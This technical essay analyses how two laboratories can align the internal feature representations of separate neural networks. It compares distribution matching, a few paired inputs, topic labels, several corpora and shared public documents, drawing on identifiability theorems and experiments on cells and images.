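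| X | 10% of tokens | 5% of tokens |
| Y | 5% of tokens | 10% of tokens |

Each network has one source that is active on 10% of tokens and one that is active on 5%, but X and Y have swapped rates between the networks. Matching sources by their distributions therefore pairs X in network 1 with Y in network 2, and Y with X. The resulting map carries the first marginal exactly onto the second. The true map M does not, because it sends the source active on 10% of tokens in network 1 to the source active on 5% in network 2.

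More data makes the laboratories more confident in the wrong answer. By the author's calculation, about 210 independent tokens per corpus are enough to bring the true match to the threshold for rejection at the 5% level. Other checks don't reveal the error either. The marginals have no linear symmetry, so CERTIFY could confirm that only one map fits, and restarts of a good algorithm would all return that map, even though it is wrong.

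Two features in real corpora would rarely swap rates so exactly. With only a few features, a less exact shift would leave some sources without an exact match. That might alert the laboratories, although private sources would also lack a match. In a large dictionary, another feature will usually have the new rate. The earlier estimate spread 16,384 rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 10%. On that scale, a feature whose rate rises from 1% to 1.1% passes about 170 others, so its nearest match by rate is almost certainly wrong.

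### What a few pairs add

The alignment map doesn't depend on how common the features are, so any input that both networks process gives correct information about it. If X is active on a shared token and Y is not, network 2's activation lies along its direction for X, but the swapped map predicts its direction for Y. If the features are independent, exactly one of them is active on 14% of tokens in either corpus. Twenty random pairs therefore have a 95% chance of revealing the swap, which can't be detected even from a million unpaired activations.

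It takes more pairs to find the whole map than to reject one wrong map. Timilsina and colleagues look for projections Q₁ and Q₂ that give the two networks' data the same distribution. Their Theorem 3 adds the constraint that Q₁x = Q₂y for every available pair. The theorem assumes modality variability, mixing matrices with full column rank, and shared sources whose joint distribution has a density. With at least as many pairs as shared sources, the projections recover those sources in the same coordinates. The sources no longer have to be independent or have values that fill a box, and several of them can have the same distribution.

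The proof begins with modality variability, which removes the private sources, as before, and leaves Q₁x = Θ₁c and Q₂y = Θ₂c. For each pair, Θ₁c = Θ₂c, so the matrix Θ₁⁻¹Θ₂ leaves that value of c unchanged. With as many random pairs as shared sources, the values of c span the whole space with probability 1. A matrix that leaves all of them unchanged must be the identity, so Θ₁ = Θ₂.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses only the pairs, and it needs at least as many pairs as there are shared and private sources in total. With fewer, some weighted sum of all these sources is zero on every pair, so CCA can find projections that include private sources and still agree on every pair by accident. With 256 shared sources and 500 private ones in each network, CCA would need 1,256 pairs. Theorem 3 would need 256, because the unpaired data rule out the private sources.

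Timilsina and colleagues tested the theorem on three shared sources with the same Laplace distribution, a case that Theorem 1 doesn't cover, and report that at least three pairs were necessary. In principle, one should have been enough, because the only symmetries of three such sources are the 48 ways to reorder them and flip their signs, and each of these except the identity changes a randomly drawn c. The other two pairs may have helped the optimization. For Gaussian sources, fewer pairs than sources are never enough, because some reflection always leaves every pair unchanged.

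On-off features don't have a density, so the theorem doesn't cover them. If two features are off in every pair, the pairs can't distinguish them. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 random pairs, so it would be better to choose texts that contain the features of interest.

Theorem 3 also doesn't repair the swap between X and Y, because it still requires the two projected distributions to match. Only the swapped map matches them, and only the true map fits the pairs, so no map meets both requirements. In practice, the algorithm penalizes violations of each requirement, so it would return a compromise that depends on the penalty weights. Laboratories that suspect a shift should fit the map to the pairs alone or correct for the shift first.

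### Cells with no pairs, one pair and 256 pairs

Timilsina and colleagues also tried their method on 1,874 human lung cancer cells. The dataset recorded both the gene activity and the accessible DNA of each cell, so the true pairs were known. The two kinds of data had 815 and 2,613 coordinates, and the method assumed 256 shared sources. They trained it on 1,534 cells and tested whether it could match the two measurements of each of the other 340.

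The score was how often a cell's true partner was among its nearest neighbors. With no pairs, the method scored about three times as high as an earlier autoencoder, which used at least 256 pairs and a label for how long each cell was treated. With one pair, the method reached about five times the autoencoder's score, and its score kept rising as more pairs were added, up to 256.

A large gain from one pair is surprising when the theorem requires 256. It would make sense if the unpaired data had left only a few alternatives, such as reversed signs, and the pair helped rule some out. The ratios make the method look somewhat better than it is because the autoencoder's accuracy was low. It was at most about 20%, since five times that accuracy can't exceed 100%. Both kinds of data came from the same cells, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the populations differ.

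Shrestha and colleagues used the same cells to test their theorem that one pair can be enough. They fitted a linear map and found that a single pair helped meaningfully only when they also penalized maps in which each input coordinate affects many output coordinates. They used ten pairs for a harder task, turning outlines into photographs of rotated shoes. Their sparsity assumption poorly suits raw activations, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary and M will usually have few zeros. It might better suit a map between SAE latents.

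### Matching within labelled groups

Labels can replace pairs. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proposes diversified distribution matching, which searches for a single map that matches the two distributions within every labelled group. The label must be something the correct map leaves unchanged, such as the topic of a text.

In our example, suppose that both corpora contain only texts about sport and cooking. Sport makes up 75% of corpus A and 25% of corpus B, and this is the only reason that the rates differ:

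| Feature | Sport | Cooking | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 5% |
| Y | 2.5% | 12.5% | 5% | 10% |

If the laboratories compare only their sport texts, the rate in both networks is 12.5% for X and 2.5% for Y, so only the correct match fits. Neither laboratory has to reveal a document, but they must label topics in the same way, and the rates within each topic must be the same in both corpora. If the sport texts are about football in one corpus and tennis in the other, the same error can return.

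Labels help even when the populations are identical, because the same map must align every labeled group. Shrestha and Fu give the example of two Gaussian groups with different means. Reflecting the data about either group's mean preserves that group but not the other. In general, they require that for any two separate regions of the data space, at least one group has different probabilities in the two regions. Then no continuous map other than the identity preserves every group, so the alignment is unique even among nonlinear maps.

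*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) notes that two groups can be enough, but more groups make success more likely. If any two groups fail the condition with probability at most ρ, Shrestha and Fu give 1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2) as a lower bound on the chance of success with I groups. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is 50% for two groups and 99.9% for five. This is optimistic because the formula treats the failures of different pairs as independent, even though pairs can share a group. A second theorem shows that if the condition fails only on regions with a diameter of at most r, and the true map stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the error is at most 2rL.

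They tested the method on images by measuring the perceptual distance between each translated image and its true counterpart, where lower is better. With digit labels, the distance for turning digits into rotated digits was 0.11, against 0.25 to 0.34 for methods that matched only the overall distributions. For outlines and rotated shoes, the distance was 0.29 with labels for four types of shoe, against 0.38 for the best competitor, which used the same labels in a different way. These results are good evidence that coarse labels can remove false matches, at least when the label is closely tied to what the map must preserve.

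For a large dictionary, labels would also break many near ties. In the earlier estimate, a typical feature had about 35 others with rates within 1% of its own. If rates in two topics were unrelated, the expected number this close in both would be about 0.08. Rates in different topics are related, so the real gain would be smaller, and each topic would have fewer tokens for estimating its rates.

### Using several corpora

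Both laboratories could also sample from A and B, still using different documents. Each would see that one source falls from 10% to 5% between the corpora while the other rises from 5% to 10%. This change identifies X and Y in both networks. The laboratories have to agree on the kinds of text but don't need a shared document or a topic label.

Xu and colleagues' theorem, which recovers correlated variables from changes in their scales, also relies on differences between data sets. It requires all the data sets to share a mixing matrix, so it can apply to one network run on several corpora but not directly to two networks. In simulations with ten variables and 5,000 samples per data set, ten data sets were enough for an average correlation of 0.998 between the estimated and true variables. FastICA, which assumes the variables are independent, reached 0.78.

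Each laboratory could apply this method to its own network on the same series of corpora, then match variables by how their scales change from one corpus to the next. This extension is the author's suggestion and appears to be untested. It would be only approximate for on–off features, because the model allows only the scales to change. When "dog" becomes more common, for example, its correlation with "animal" usually changes too.

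Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, allow nonlinear mixing. Some latent variables, called content, have the same distribution in every data set, while the distributions of others, called style, differ between data sets. If content and style are independent and the style distributions differ enough, two data sets are sufficient to separate content from style.

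Their method doesn't require the number of content or style variables in advance. It could therefore store everything as style and output a constant as content, which would match perfectly across the data sets. They prevent this by using as few style coordinates as possible.

This result also assumes one mixing function for all the data sets. A laboratory could use it to find which part of its own network's activations has a stable distribution across corpora. In our example, X and Y would both count as style, so the method would set them aside without matching them.

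### Running both networks on the same text

The simplest alternative to these aids is for both laboratories to process the same few hundred public documents. At 1,000 tokens each, 300 documents give 300,000 pairs of activations. By the author's estimate, processing them takes a model with 8 billion parameters about 5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or roughly a minute on a modern data-center GPU. Tokenizer differences need not be an obstacle, since Ognev and colleagues matched activations across different tokenizers.

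| Aid | What the laboratories must supply | Can it repair the swap of X and Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and matched distributions (Timilsina and colleagues) | As many pairs as shared sources | No, because the distributions must still match |
| One pair and a sparse map (Shrestha and colleagues) | One to ten pairs | No, for the same reason |
| Labelled groups (Shrestha and Fu) | A label for every input | Yes, if the rates agree within each group |
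| Several corpora (the author's suggestion) | New samples of the same kinds of text | Yes, if the rates change in distinctive ways |
| Common inputs | A few hundred documents that both networks process | Yes |

A few hundred documents will sometimes be too few. If 1% of documents are in French, a sample of 300 will include only about three French ones. The laboratories could add more French texts, since the pairs don't have to be representative of either corpus. Text encoders produce one vector per document, so 300 documents give only 300 pairs, which is too few for ordinary regression on an encoder with 768 coordinates. In that case, combining the pairs with unpaired data could be worthwhile, provided the two populations match.

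Even if the original documents are confidential, we can get pairs by running both networks on the same public text. This is impossible if either network is no longer available, for example because its owner has deleted it or withdrawn access and only stored activations remain. We also can't get pairs this way for stolen embeddings from an unknown encoder, or when measuring a cell destroys it. The two networks may also accept different kinds of input, although captioned images can provide pairs for a vision model and a language model.

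Even then, the laboratories may be able to recover some shared information. If they kept the original texts, they can label the topics afterwards. They can also compare cryptographic hashes of their documents to find any that both collections contain, without revealing the rest.
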